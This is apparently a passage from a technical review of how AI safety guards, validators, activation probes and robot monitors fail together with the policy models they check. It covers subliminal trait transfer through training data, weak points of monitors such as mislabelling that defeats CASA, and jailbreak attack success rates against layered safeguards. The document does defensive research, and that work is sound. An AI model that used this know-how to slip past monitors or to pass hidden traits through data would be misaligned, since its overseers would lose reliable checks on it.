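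Choosing another base probably won't fix this weakness. Suppose a policy model and a guard each fail to recognise 60 per cent of the harmful combinations. Together they would miss 60 per cent if they fail on the same ones, and still 36 per cent if they fail independently. Palaskar and colleagues' accuracy scores don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Training aimed at the weakness may help more, as it made JudiAct much better than its base model at recognising risks of this kind. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) pairs one question with several pictures that call for different safety labels, so a model can't learn the right label from the words alone. Training on these examples improved safety judgements in VLMs of three architectures.

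Adding image input to a guard does not ensure that it will catch dangers shown in images. *VLSBench* (2024) paired harmless-sounding questions with pictures that revealed the danger, and both the text-only and vision versions of Llama Guard 3 failed to recognise the risk.

Benchmark scores can also exaggerate progress. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier could do well on each of five public vision-language safety benchmarks using only the picture or only the text. On pairs of questions about the same photograph, a probe without access to the photograph ranked an unsafe case above a safe one about 96 per cent of the time. A safety classifier might learn the same shortcut and score well without learning to combine the picture with the text.

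### Hidden transfer through training data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model could pick up another model's preferences from data with no apparent connection to them, which they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of them. The student never received the teacher's instruction. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

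When the teacher and student were both copies of Qwen2.5-7B and the animal was a wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to as much as 50.4 per cent. But the share fell to 12.9 per cent when Nief and colleagues removed the default instruction that had preceded every training example. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

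Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, found a smaller effect in VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a teacher to prefer pictures of one animal, and a control teacher to choose that animal half the time on the same pictures. Both teachers then counted the geometric shapes in new pictures and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. For four shapes, for instance, they had to write eight numbers between 25 and 49. The researchers kept only pictures for which both teachers followed the rule, so the two sets of training data differed only in which permitted numbers they contained.

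They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each set and asked both students to choose among pictures of six animals. The biased teacher's student chose the favoured animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than the control student did. Its explanations also contained more of the biased teacher's words and phrases, even when all the models chose the same picture.

### Why a common starting point matters

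The standard explanation for subliminal learning relies on teacher and student starting from the same weights, θ₀. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that gave it the preference. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Suppose the student takes one training step, with step size η, to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Its weights change by

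δ = ηJᵀJd.

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

d·δ = ηdᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore tends to move towards the teacher in the space of weights, whether the training inputs concern wolves or numbers. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J, and d no longer points from the student to the teacher, so the argument fails.

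This simplified version holds for small steps and for students that learn from the teacher's full outputs. A list of sampled numbers gives only noisy information about those outputs. A student can also move closer to the teacher without showing every one of the teacher's traits more strongly.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the starting point matters. They used small Pythia language models trained on the same texts but with different random initial weights, a different text order, or both. A run counted as successful if the student's preference for the target animal was stronger than every control student's.

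| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Text order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A policy model and a guard fine-tuned from the same base correspond to the top row. Using different bases made transfer much rarer and weaker in these models, but it doesn't rule transfer out. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction for three animals.

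Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, which contradicts the claim that it occurs only with LoRA. Their models had 160 million parameters, so it isn't clear which result applies to a typical guard. The question matters less for guards such as JudiAct and CORA's Guardian, because their developers trained them with adapters.

Filtering the data for suspicious words won't stop the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred just as often, and 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia models. In larger OLMo models only 5 to 36 per cent remained, so the order or context of the numbers must matter in those models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens.

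### Training a classifier on the policy model's outputs

A developer may want to train a guard on the policy model's outputs because they contain the mistakes that the guard has to catch. The risk depends on who supplies the labels. If people label the outputs, the guard learns to predict their judgements, and the gradient argument doesn't apply because the policy model didn't write the training targets. Such data could even reduce joint failures.

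If the policy model writes the labels, the guard will learn its errors of judgement, and those errors will be visible in the data. For example, an agent that trusts fake system alerts would label a tap on one as safe. Human reviewers could find and correct such labels. But if the guard started from the same base and learned from the agent's written reasoning as well as its labels, it might pick up some of the agent's trust in alerts from examples unrelated to alerts, and a review of the data would not reveal this. None of these experiments involved training a safety classifier, so it is unknown whether this happens or how strong the effect would be.

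Zhang, Li and Chen trained a Qwen guard with Gemini as the teacher. Using a teacher from another model family should weaken the hidden channel, but the guard can still learn the teacher's visible mistakes.

Evaluation can also be distorted when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges that grade student models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Each judge favored its own student, most clearly when the student was small, and the bias was hardest to detect on subjective questions. Whether a response is harmful is often subjective. A developer who generates an assistant's training data with one model and checks the assistant with a close relative of that model may therefore get verdicts that are too favourable, even if the assistant and the judge have different base models.

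### Weights, data, teachers and hard inputs

Two models from the same family may fail on the same inputs because they started from the same weights, learned from the same data or were distilled from the same teacher model. They may also do so because some inputs are hard for every model. Most of these studies can't separate the causes.

Bugaud's within-family correlation of 0.67 is an average over 15 pairs, ten of them among five versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Three of those versions are fine-tunes of the 7-billion-parameter model and started from the same weights. The other two have 32 and 72 billion parameters, so their language models can't have started from those weights. Another pair is a single Molmo model with two different prompts. Only four of the 15 pairs therefore clearly have a common starting point, and the family average is a poor guide to the correlation for those four.

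Fine-tuning also made the versions of the 7-billion-parameter model less alike. On questions about text in pictures, the two LoRA versions scored 82.9 and 82.4 per cent, while the full fine-tune, which Bugaud trained on a different benchmark, scored 67.2. The full fine-tune made many errors that the LoRA versions didn't. Those errors would make it less useful as a guard without making it fail on more of the questions the LoRA versions got wrong.

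Shared weights can matter for deliberate attacks as well as ordinary errors. Inputs that an attacker crafts on a public base model can affect private models fine-tuned from it, though full fine-tuning often blocks simple transfer.

Input difficulty probably accounts for much of what unrelated models have in common. In the estimation experiment, the correlation was 0.59 for different models and 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Two fine-tunes of one base would probably fall between those values, depending on how different fine-tuning had made them. The 0.59 doesn't measure difficulty alone, because developers train on much of the same public text and models from different companies may have learned the same falsehoods.

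Testing the policy model with two equally accurate guards from different bases would control for how hard the inputs are, but not for whether a guard shares a teacher with the policy model. A fuller experiment would train two guards from each base, one with the policy model's teacher and the other with an unrelated teacher.

Even this experiment wouldn't separate the effects of a base's weights from those of the data that produced them. That would take two bases trained on the same data from different initial weights, like the small Pythia models.

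## One network as both actor and checker

The closest form of sharing is to use one set of weights both to do a task and to check the result. H Company trained Holo1 to do both for a web agent called Surfer-H. In *Surfer-H Meets Holo1*, Andreux, Baldas Skuk and colleagues (2025) tested the agent first with Holo1 as the checker, then with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Three jobs for one model

Surfer-H works from screenshots alone. At each step, the policy writes a short thought, takes notes if needed, and chooses an action such as scrolling or typing. If the action involves a particular button or field, the policy describes it in words and a localizer turns the description into coordinates. When the policy gives a final answer, a validator receives the task, the answer and the most recent screenshots, and returns a yes or no with an explanation. The task ends if the validator returns a yes; otherwise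 the explanation goes into the agent's memory and the agent tries again, for up to ten attempts of 30 steps each.

This validator checks whether an answer is right rather than whether an action is safe. The arrangement still resembles a policy model with a safety classifier, because a wrong answer normally reaches the user only if the policy produces it and the validator approves it. If the agent runs out of attempts, however, it has to answer even without the validator's approval.

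Andreux and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct on the same mixture of 31.46 billion tokens. About half of the mixture taught the models to find elements on a page, and about a third covered other visual skills, such as reading charts. Policy data, taken from successful runs by agents, made up 15.48 per cent. Validator data made up only 1.45 per cent but contained more than a million examples. The data for other visual skills also included a kind of checking, in which the models judged whether a proposed click matched its purpose. This made up 8.59 per cent of the whole mixture.

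The validator's training examples paired real answers from agents with verdicts and explanations written by frontier vision-language models. This kept the policy from labelling its own work, the most obvious way for its errors of judgement to enter the validator's training data, but the policy and the validator still share all their weights.

### Replacing GPT-4o as the validator

The test used WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Surfer-H completed within a given number of attempts. For each model size, both rows use the same localizer.

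| Policy | Validator | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Cost per task (10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1-7B | GPT-4o | 69.6 | 80.8 | 88.2 | 92.2 | $0.13 |
| Holo1-7B | Holo1-7B | 55.4 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 80.4 | $0.06 |
| Holo1-3B | GPT-4o | 62.9 | 77.3 | 87.0 | 89.7 | $0.11 |
| Holo1-3B | Holo1-3B | 50.7 | 63.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 | $0.04 |

With ten attempts, using Holo1 as its own validator lowered success by 11.8 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 16.5 points at 3 billion, but it cut the cost by more than half.

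Self-checking can be a reasonable choice on a small budget. At about $0.05 per task, five self-checked attempts by the larger model succeeded more often than one attempt checked by GPT-4o (75.7 against 69.6 per cent). At $0.07, however, two attempts checked by GPT-4o matched the success rate of ten self-checked attempts.

With a single attempt, the larger model scored 14.2 points lower when it checked itself. This is puzzling because the validator receives an answer only after the policy has finished, so it shouldn't be able to improve the first one. The scoring may have counted rejected answers as failures, or the live websites may have behaved differently in the two runs, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

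Retries also helped less when Holo1 was the validator than when GPT-4o was. At 7 billion parameters, the agent with GPT-4o recovered a net 74 per cent of its initial failures between the first and tenth attempts, while the self-checking agent recovered 56 per cent. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 72 and 46 per cent.

### A weaker validator or a shared blind spot

Andreux and colleagues suggest that validation may be harder than choosing actions and may need a larger model. That would explain the drop even if the policy and validator shared no blind spots. GPT-4o comes from a different developer, but it is probably also a better judge of web answers than a model with 7 billion parameters. A better judge would raise the success rate even if its errors overlapped with the policy's as much as Holo1's do.

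The comparison between the two model sizes is inconclusive. With ten attempts, self-checking reduced the larger model's performance less than the smaller model's, as expected if validation improves with size, but with one attempt it reduced the larger model's performance more.

The success rate also combines two kinds of validator error. If the validator approves a wrong answer, the result is a joint failure. If it rejects a right one, it wastes an attempt, and the agent may replace the right answer with a wrong one. Andreux and colleagues report neither rate. The self-checking 7-billion-parameter agent failed on 19.6 per cent of tasks after ten attempts, so by their scoring Holo1 approved a wrong final answer on at most 19.6 per cent of tasks.

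GPT-4o also scored the results, by a majority vote of three samples. When GPT-4o is the validator as well, the agent keeps trying until GPT-4o approves an answer, which GPT-4o then scores. Suppose the policy can't solve a certain task, and GPT-4o has a 10 per cent chance of approving each wrong answer. If those chances were independent, it would approve one within ten attempts 65 per cent of the time. A scorer with the same weaknesses would count many of those answers as successes. The chances are probably not independent, so the scores should be inflated less than this, but the inflation still favours the agent with GPT-4o as validator. Judges also tend to be lenient towards models similar to themselves, which is another reason to use an unrelated scorer.

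The test tasks weren't new to Holo1 either, since some of its policy data came from runs on the same 643 tasks. A version trained without those runs scored 87.7 per cent instead of 92.2, with GPT-4o as the validator in both cases. The validator examples came from the same collection of websites, so the experiment doesn't show how well Holo1 would check itself on unfamiliar sites.

The missing control is again an equally accurate checker built from another base model. A researcher could fine-tune a VLM of similar size from another family on the same validator examples, then confirm that it matches Holo1's accuracy on answers from unrelated agents. Suppose both validators approve 25 per cent of those agents' wrong answers. If Holo1 approves 40 per cent of its own wrong answers and the other validator approves 28 per cent of them, the 12-point difference is the effect of self-checking. Testing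 a third validator, fine-tuned separately from Qwen2.5-VL, would show how much of that effect comes from the common base and how much from using a single set of weights. People, or at least a model unrelated to all three, would have to score the answers.

### Toxicity and the successor system

Andreux and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged the base models' safety, using ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech. The share of toxic responses fell from 3.7 to 2.1 per cent for the smaller model but rose from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent for the larger one. They conclude that training preserved safety well. Both rates are low, but the larger model's rate tripled, and without the number of responses a reader can't tell whether the change is due to chance. The test also covers only hateful text, so it doesn't show whether the agent would carry out a harmful task on a website.

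H Company's next system, *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), relied less on the company's own models. It kept Holo1.5 as the localizer and combined it with frontier models from other companies. The validator remained a separate module but received more evidence, including the agent's reasoning and its sequence of actions. That evidence can reveal where a run went wrong, although plausible reasoning might also lead the validator to accept a bad answer. Surfer 2 reached 97.1 per cent on WebVoyager, but on a revised set of 590 tasks and with stronger models throughout, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the new validator. Andreux and colleagues don't present the change of models as a response to shared errors, and they still call for a new VLM that would make such systems cheaper.

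### Classifiers that read activations

Holo1 has to process the screenshots again when it validates an answer. A probe avoids this second pass by reading activations the policy model has already computed.

To train a linear probe, the developer runs labelled inputs through the frozen policy model and stores the activation h for each. The label y is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one. The developer then chooses the probe's weights w and constant b to minimise

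−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + c‖w‖², where p = σ(w·h + b).

The sum penalises confident wrong predictions. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. Training takes little compute because it can reuse the stored activations. At run time, the probe needs only one multiplication for each entry of h.

An outside guard has to detect possible problems from the screenshot and the proposed action. The policy model's activations can contain more specific information about how it is processing the task. For example, a tap on "Allow" is the same action whether the agent is following the user's request or an instruction hidden in the page, but the activations may differ.

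*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compares a linear probe with larger classifiers that also read the base model's activations. The most elaborate is a miniature version of the base model that runs beside it and receives its activations at every layer. Apple calls these classifiers adapters, but unlike LoRA adapters, they leave the base model's activations unchanged and add less than 1 per cent to the computation. A LoRA adapter changes the activations, so a LoRA guard has to process the whole input again, which adds 100 per cent.

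Krishna and colleagues tested the designs on text-only models. The two tasks were recognising unsafe responses and recognising summaries that contain invented facts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Classifier | Unsafe responses (Qwen / Mistral) | Invented facts (Qwen / Mistral) |
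|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted to judge | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Small separate guard | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.62 |
| Miniature side network | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Full-size LoRA guard | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.92 |

On unsafe responses, Qwen did little better than chance when prompted, but a probe on its activations reached 0.90. Part of that difference comes from training, since the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model didn't. The results on invented facts are better evidence that the activations are useful, because the probe on Qwen and the small separate guard both learned from labels, and the probe did much better.

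On invented facts, the linear probe for Mistral scored 0.62, while the side network scored 0.90 on the same base model. The activations evidently contained useful information that the probe's single weighted sum couldn't extract, so a low probe score doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

All the strong classifiers in this comparison, including the full-size guard, depend on the same base model. The test examples also came from existing datasets rather than from the base models' own mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier that reads activations can be accurate while using little compute, but not whether it fails on the same inputs as the policy model.

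Krishna and colleagues also used a classifier of this kind to control the policy model's answers. A second side network, trained for safety, computes its own logits, and the system blends them with the base model's:

softmax[λ z(base) + (1 − λ) z(safety)].

If the classifier flags the request, λ drops and the safety network has more influence on the answer. Otherwise the base model answers as usual. This combination improved safety by 93 per cent on StrongREJECT, a test of responses to harmful requests, while keeping 98 per cent of the base model's score on a general conversation benchmark. But if the classifier misses a harmful request, the safety network never switches on.

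### A safety label before the answer

*Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding* (Kumar, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes CASA, a method that trains the policy model to act as its own classifier by writing a label, safe or unsafe, before it answers. The researchers plotted the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, images and sound, and found that harmful and harmless questions fell in different regions. Attackers could still get the model to answer harmful requests, so they reasoned that its activations contained useful information about harm that wasn't affecting its answers. The plot doesn't fully support this, because it shows plainly worded questions rather than the disguised ones used in attacks.

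The model was fine-tuned with LoRA on about 6,200 harmful questions, each followed by the unsafe label and a refusal, and 10,000 ordinary questions, each followed by the safe label and an answer. All of these examples were text. A small added attention module compares the activations for the user's prompt with those for a fixed sentence stating that the input contains a malicious request, and outputs a number v between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the logit for the unsafe label by v and the logit for the safe label by 1 − v. At run time, the model must choose one of the two labels before writing anything else.

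The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter model. In the audio attack, a recording spells out a dangerous word letter by letter, and the written request refers to it.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | JailbreakV-28k (images) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | Spelled-out audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 37.7 | 81.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.9 | 14.9 | 71.0 |
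| Label first, no attention module | 13.2 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| CASA | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| CASA with a safety instruction | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Although CASA learned from text, it stopped most attacks delivered through images and sound. This is an advantage of working inside the policy model, whose later layers already combine the different kinds of input. A guard that accepts only text would need a separate way to process a recording.

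The label alone helped less than the idea behind CASA would suggest. Without the attention module, writing the label first was worse than ordinary safety training on both image benchmarks. Most of the improvement on audio came from the module, an added, trained component. So the results don't show that making a model write the label first is enough to make it use what it has learned about harm.

CASA also stopped every attack in which the attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer. These attacks succeeded against the original model 65 to 85 per cent of the time.

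The label and the answer aren't separate safeguards, though. The probability that CASA answers a harmful request with the safe label in place is

P(safe label | request) × P(answer | request, safe label).

In training, an answer always followed the safe label, so the second probability is likely to be high even for a harmful request. An attacker who can get a harmful request labeled safe has therefore defeated most of the protection. The study took its attacks from existing benchmarks and templates rather than from attempts to cause this mislabeling. Kumar and colleagues also limited the method to openly malicious requests, which excludes requests with harmless wording that become dangerous in the scene shown.

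### Monitoring a robot's progress from inside

Speed matters more for robots. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a robot's mistakes can be physically irreversible and that a slow safety check may come too late to help. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy model, built on a VLM, that outputs robot movements. A probe can check a VLA with almost no delay because it uses activations the VLA already computes for each decision.

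In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate how much of a task a robot has left to do. Their policy model was π0.5, a VLA based on Google's PaliGemma. They used only successful runs and labelled each moment t of a run of length T with the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T. The probe learned to predict this number from the average activation in one layer. At run time, the monitor computes

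score = predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run. Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps. At step 60, the robot should have 40 per cent left. If the probe estimates 70 per cent, the score is 0.3 and the robot is well behind. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The probe has about 2,000 parameters and runs in 0.026 milliseconds, while Robometer, a separate VLM with 4 billion parameters, takes 550 milliseconds. On 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the probe had an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.779 for Robometer as released and 0.922 after it was fine-tuned on examples that included failures. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many failures or catch them late. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs, the probe had caught only 19 per cent of failures by the middle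 of the run and 64 per cent by the end.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the base model, which had no robot training. In that comparison, the PaliGemma probe had an AUC of 0.88 and the π0.5 probe had an AUC of 0.93. Training on robot actions added useful information, but most of the signal was already in the base model. A monitor that reads the policy's own activations may therefore have only a modest advantage over one that reads a related model's activations.

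On a real robot arm, the AUC for recognising failed moments varied widely across six tasks, from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26, worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans. The researchers suggest that a few spilled beans may hardly change the activations. Yet probes trained on other tasks reached an AUC of 0.84 on coffee beans, so the activations must have contained some signal, and the problem may be how the original probe was trained. With only 20 runs per task, the results could also be due to chance.

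The paper gives an average of 0.78 for the six tasks, but the individual scores average 0.72. Another detector that reads the same activations and looks for unusual ones averages 0.76 by the same calculation. So the real-robot results support reading activations more than they support this particular probe.

A monitor that tracks progress can also miss safety problems. It may not raise an alarm when a robot knocks over a glass while moving a plate on schedule. If the policy model mistakes one object for another, its activations may indicate normal progress even though the robot is doing the wrong task.

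### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo et al., 2026) evaluates a proposed movement rather than overall progress. The policy model, RynnVLA-002, proposes five small actions at a time. Pre-VLA passes these actions, along with the instruction, camera image and robot state, through a frozen network based on WorldVLA, an earlier model from some of the same researchers as RynnVLA-002. A small trained head then estimates whether the actions are valid and how much they would help. Pre-VLA runs separately from the policy, so it uses a related representation rather than the policy's live activations.

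The labels came from a critic, a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict how well a task will go from a given state. The training method compares the critic's prediction before the five actions with the reward and prediction after them, and lowers the score of actions that came shortly before a failure. This method produced about 1.28 million labelled examples without human work. An "invalid" action is therefore one the critic scored badly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may be biased when the robot meets unfamiliar conditions.

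If a movement's estimated probability of being valid is too low, the policy proposes another, up to five times. In simulation, this raised the average success rate from 30.79 to 37.62 per cent. Choosing among proposals at random gave no consistent improvement. On six tasks that the policy already did well, the success rate rose from 86.51 to 90.72 per cent with the validity check.

Each check took 183.9 milliseconds, thousands of times as long as a progress probe. With the repeated proposals, the average time per decision rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds.

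Pre-VLA let through only 2 per cent of invalid actions in a separate test, but the robot still failed most of its tasks. A filter can't help much if the policy rarely proposes a good movement. When all the proposals fail the check, the system still carries out the one with the highest estimated benefit. This keeps the robot moving but makes Pre-VLA unsuitable as the only safeguard against harmful movements.

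### A check that also uses the robot's joints

The classifiers described so far judge a situation from a learned representation of the policy's inputs. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the camera image with the robot's physical state. It uses the robot's joint angles, recent actions and kinematics (the geometry that relates joint angles to the gripper's position) to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move. If the image doesn't match, the camera feed may be old or altered.

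The policy model was π0, a predecessor of π0.5, and the researchers left it unchanged. They disturbed the system in four ways, with 2,000 simulated runs for each condition. A patterned patch over part of the image cut the success rate from 93.0 to 49.3 per cent, and ActFovea restored it to 90.3 per cent. ActFovea also raised the success rate from 76.2 to 86.0 per cent when the camera was delayed by three frames, and from 83.1 to 90.1 per cent when the researchers made the policy's actions drift gradually.

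In the fourth test, the camera kept repeating one old image. ActFovea brought the robot to a safe stop in all 2,000 runs, after an average of two more small movements. Without protection, the robot completed 3 per cent of its tasks and carried on without a safe stop in the rest.

A second source of information lets a guard detect a frozen image. The guard can't detect the fault from the image alone, because an old image can look normal, but the joint sensors show that the arm has moved while the image hasn't changed. Aircraft designers also rely on different kinds of information in this way, a principle called functional diversity.

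ActFovea isn't fully independent of the policy, because it recovers from a disturbance by giving π0 corrected images and comparing the actions π0 outputs. Its repair for the patched image is also tailored to that kind of patch. Yu and colleagues exclude disturbances that occur after their check, and they don't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions. Checking physical consistency also can't reveal a bad intention. If the policy reaches smoothly for a knife when the user asked for a spoon, the image and the joint positions will still be consistent.

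### Access against dependence

A policy model may represent a danger without acting on it, which is a reason to read its activations. The argument against doing so is that the representation itself may be wrong.

Let x be everything the policy model receives, and let f(x) be all its activations at one layer. Later layers depend only on f(x). Suppose x includes a screen with a fake alert, x′ includes a screen with a genuine one, and f(x) = f(x′). The policy model then has the same probability of tapping on each. Any probe at that layer also gives both screens the same score, so it must either pass the fake alert or block the genuine one. Training the probe further can't help, because it receives identical activations for both screens. A probe at an earlier layer might still detect the difference, which is one reason to read several layers, as Apple's side network does.

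The same argument limits what a probe can add in principle. Since h is computed from x, it contains no information about the outside world that x lacks. A capable enough outside guard that receives x could compute everything the probe can. The probe's advantage is practical, because it reuses a large computation the policy has already done and adds very little of its own. An outside guard can also receive information that no probe on the policy has, such as the joint angles if the policy works from images alone, or the phone's own list of on-screen elements.

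A separate guard model built from the same base lies between these extremes. It computes its own activations, so it may keep a detail that the policy model loses, unless an image encoder shared by both models has already discarded that detail.

Whether a probe or an outside guard is the better check depends on why the policy model fails. Suppose the model errs on 100 dangerous inputs. In 60 cases its activations represent the danger but it acts anyway, and in the other 40 they don't represent it. A probe that catches 90 per cent of the first 60 and none of the other 40 would miss 46 errors. An outside guard that misses 30 per cent of both kinds would miss 30. If the activations represented the danger in 90 of the 100 cases, the probe would miss only 19 and would be the better choice.

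Using both can work better than using either alone. In the first case, if the guard's misses were unrelated to the probe's, only about 14 errors would get past both. The probe adds little delay, so an operator could run it on every action and add an outside guard for the more serious ones. But this calculation may not hold against an attacker, and some probes have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

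Krishna and colleagues' results on unsafe responses and the success of the robot probes suggest that a model's activations often contain information that its outputs don't use. But none of these experiments measured how often a policy model errs because it doesn't use its representation of a danger, rather than because it has no such representation.

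## Measuring joint failure in complete systems

An operator might surround a model with a probe, a guard model and several cheaper checks, expecting each to catch some of what the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that security researchers widely recommend such stacks but hadn't measured whether any two of the safeguards fail on different inputs. They measured this for seven safeguards around one model. They first had to decide what to count, because "these safeguards fail together" can mean three different things.

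### Three meanings of failing together

Suppose a filter and a guard model protect a chatbot, and an attacker wants the chatbot's help with ten harmful tasks. The attacker targets each safeguard separately and, for the same eight tasks, finds requests that get past the filter and requests that get past the guard model. The two safeguards are therefore vulnerable to the same harmful behaviours.

The eight requests that got past the filter may not be the same eight that got past the guard, though. Each safeguard might block all eight requests that the other missed, in which case no request found so far would get past both.

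The attacker could still try to defeat both safeguards at once. Requests that pass both might exist for five of the tasks or for none, even though neither of the separate searches found any.

| What the researcher measures | How | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviours | The attacker adapts to each safeguard separately | Whether the same kinds of harm can get past each one |
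| Failure on the same input | Every safeguard receives the same requests | Whether one request defeats both |
| Breach of the assembled system | The attacker adapts to the whole combination | What gets through in use |

Let A(x) be 1 if request x gets past safeguard A, and define B(x) in the same way. A behaviour is vulnerable at both safeguards if some x has A(x) = 1 and some x′, possibly a different request, has B(x′) = 1. Both safeguards fail on the same input x if A(x)B(x) = 1. To breach the system, an attacker must find such an x.

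The joint failure formula covers only failure on the same input, and it can mislead even there if the safeguards run in sequence and one rewrites the request. If A turns x into a(x), the attacker needs A(x)B(a(x)) = 1, but a test that gives x to both safeguards measures B(x) instead of B(a(x)).

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a model with weak safety training, Vicuna-7B-v1.5, because they could not measure how failures correlate if one safeguard never failed. They repeated the study on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses much more often. Both are older open-weight models that handle only text.

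The test covered 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, which also supplies 100 matched harmless requests. For each behaviour, an attacker looked for a request that would get past a particular safeguard and produce a harmful answer, changing its requests in response to the defence. The researchers ran every search three times with different random seeds. The table shows the results for Vicuna.

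| Safeguard | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text to which the protected model gives a low probability | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual-looking text without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the protected model's activations | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Does the same at a later layer | 73% | 26% |
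| Safety prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusals | 75% | 39% |
| Altered-copy vote | Runs the model on four altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies requests and answers with a separate 8-billion-parameter model | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | – | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | – | 2% | 83% |

The guard model did nearly all the work. The altered-copy vote helped somewhat, and the other five made no measurable difference against this attacker.

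### Correlation without any safeguard

Before comparing safeguards, the researchers attacked the unprotected model three times and recorded the behaviours on which each attack succeeded. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. No safeguard was present, so the correlation must come from the behaviours, the attacker and the scoring.

Fifteen pairs of safeguards exclude the guard model, and their correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs were above 0.62, none by more than 0.026, while the three baseline figures differ by 0.094. The study therefore can't distinguish any pair's correlation from that of two attacks on a model with no safeguards, so these correlations aren't evidence of shared blind spots. They also don't mean the safeguards fail independently, which would require a correlation near zero.

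Some behaviours are simply easier to get out of the model than others. To account for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often the attack succeeded for each behaviour on the unprotected model and calculated the partial correlation, the correlation that remains once this difficulty is taken into account. For safeguards A and B and difficulty D, the standard formula is

(r(AB) − r(AD)r(BD)) / √((1 − r(AD)²)(1 − r(BD)²)),

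where each r is an ordinary correlation. The average for the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71 per cent of the association.

It explained only 34 per cent on Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 behaviours, compared with 74 for Vicuna. The three baseline correlations for Llama 2 ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. With so few successful attacks, the researchers couldn't tell whether any pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline.

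The 71 per cent doesn't rule out an effect from a shared base, because the researchers measured difficulty on the protected model itself. If Vicuna and a guard fine-tuned from the same base shared an unusual weakness, the behaviours that exploit it would count as easy to elicit. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove the effect that a study of shared bases is meant to detect. Such a study needs to measure difficulty on unrelated models.

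All seven safeguards surround the same model, so Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected that model to explain the shared failures. They acknowledge that their design can't test this, because they never changed the model's base while keeping the safeguards fixed.

### Failures that a safeguard could have prevented

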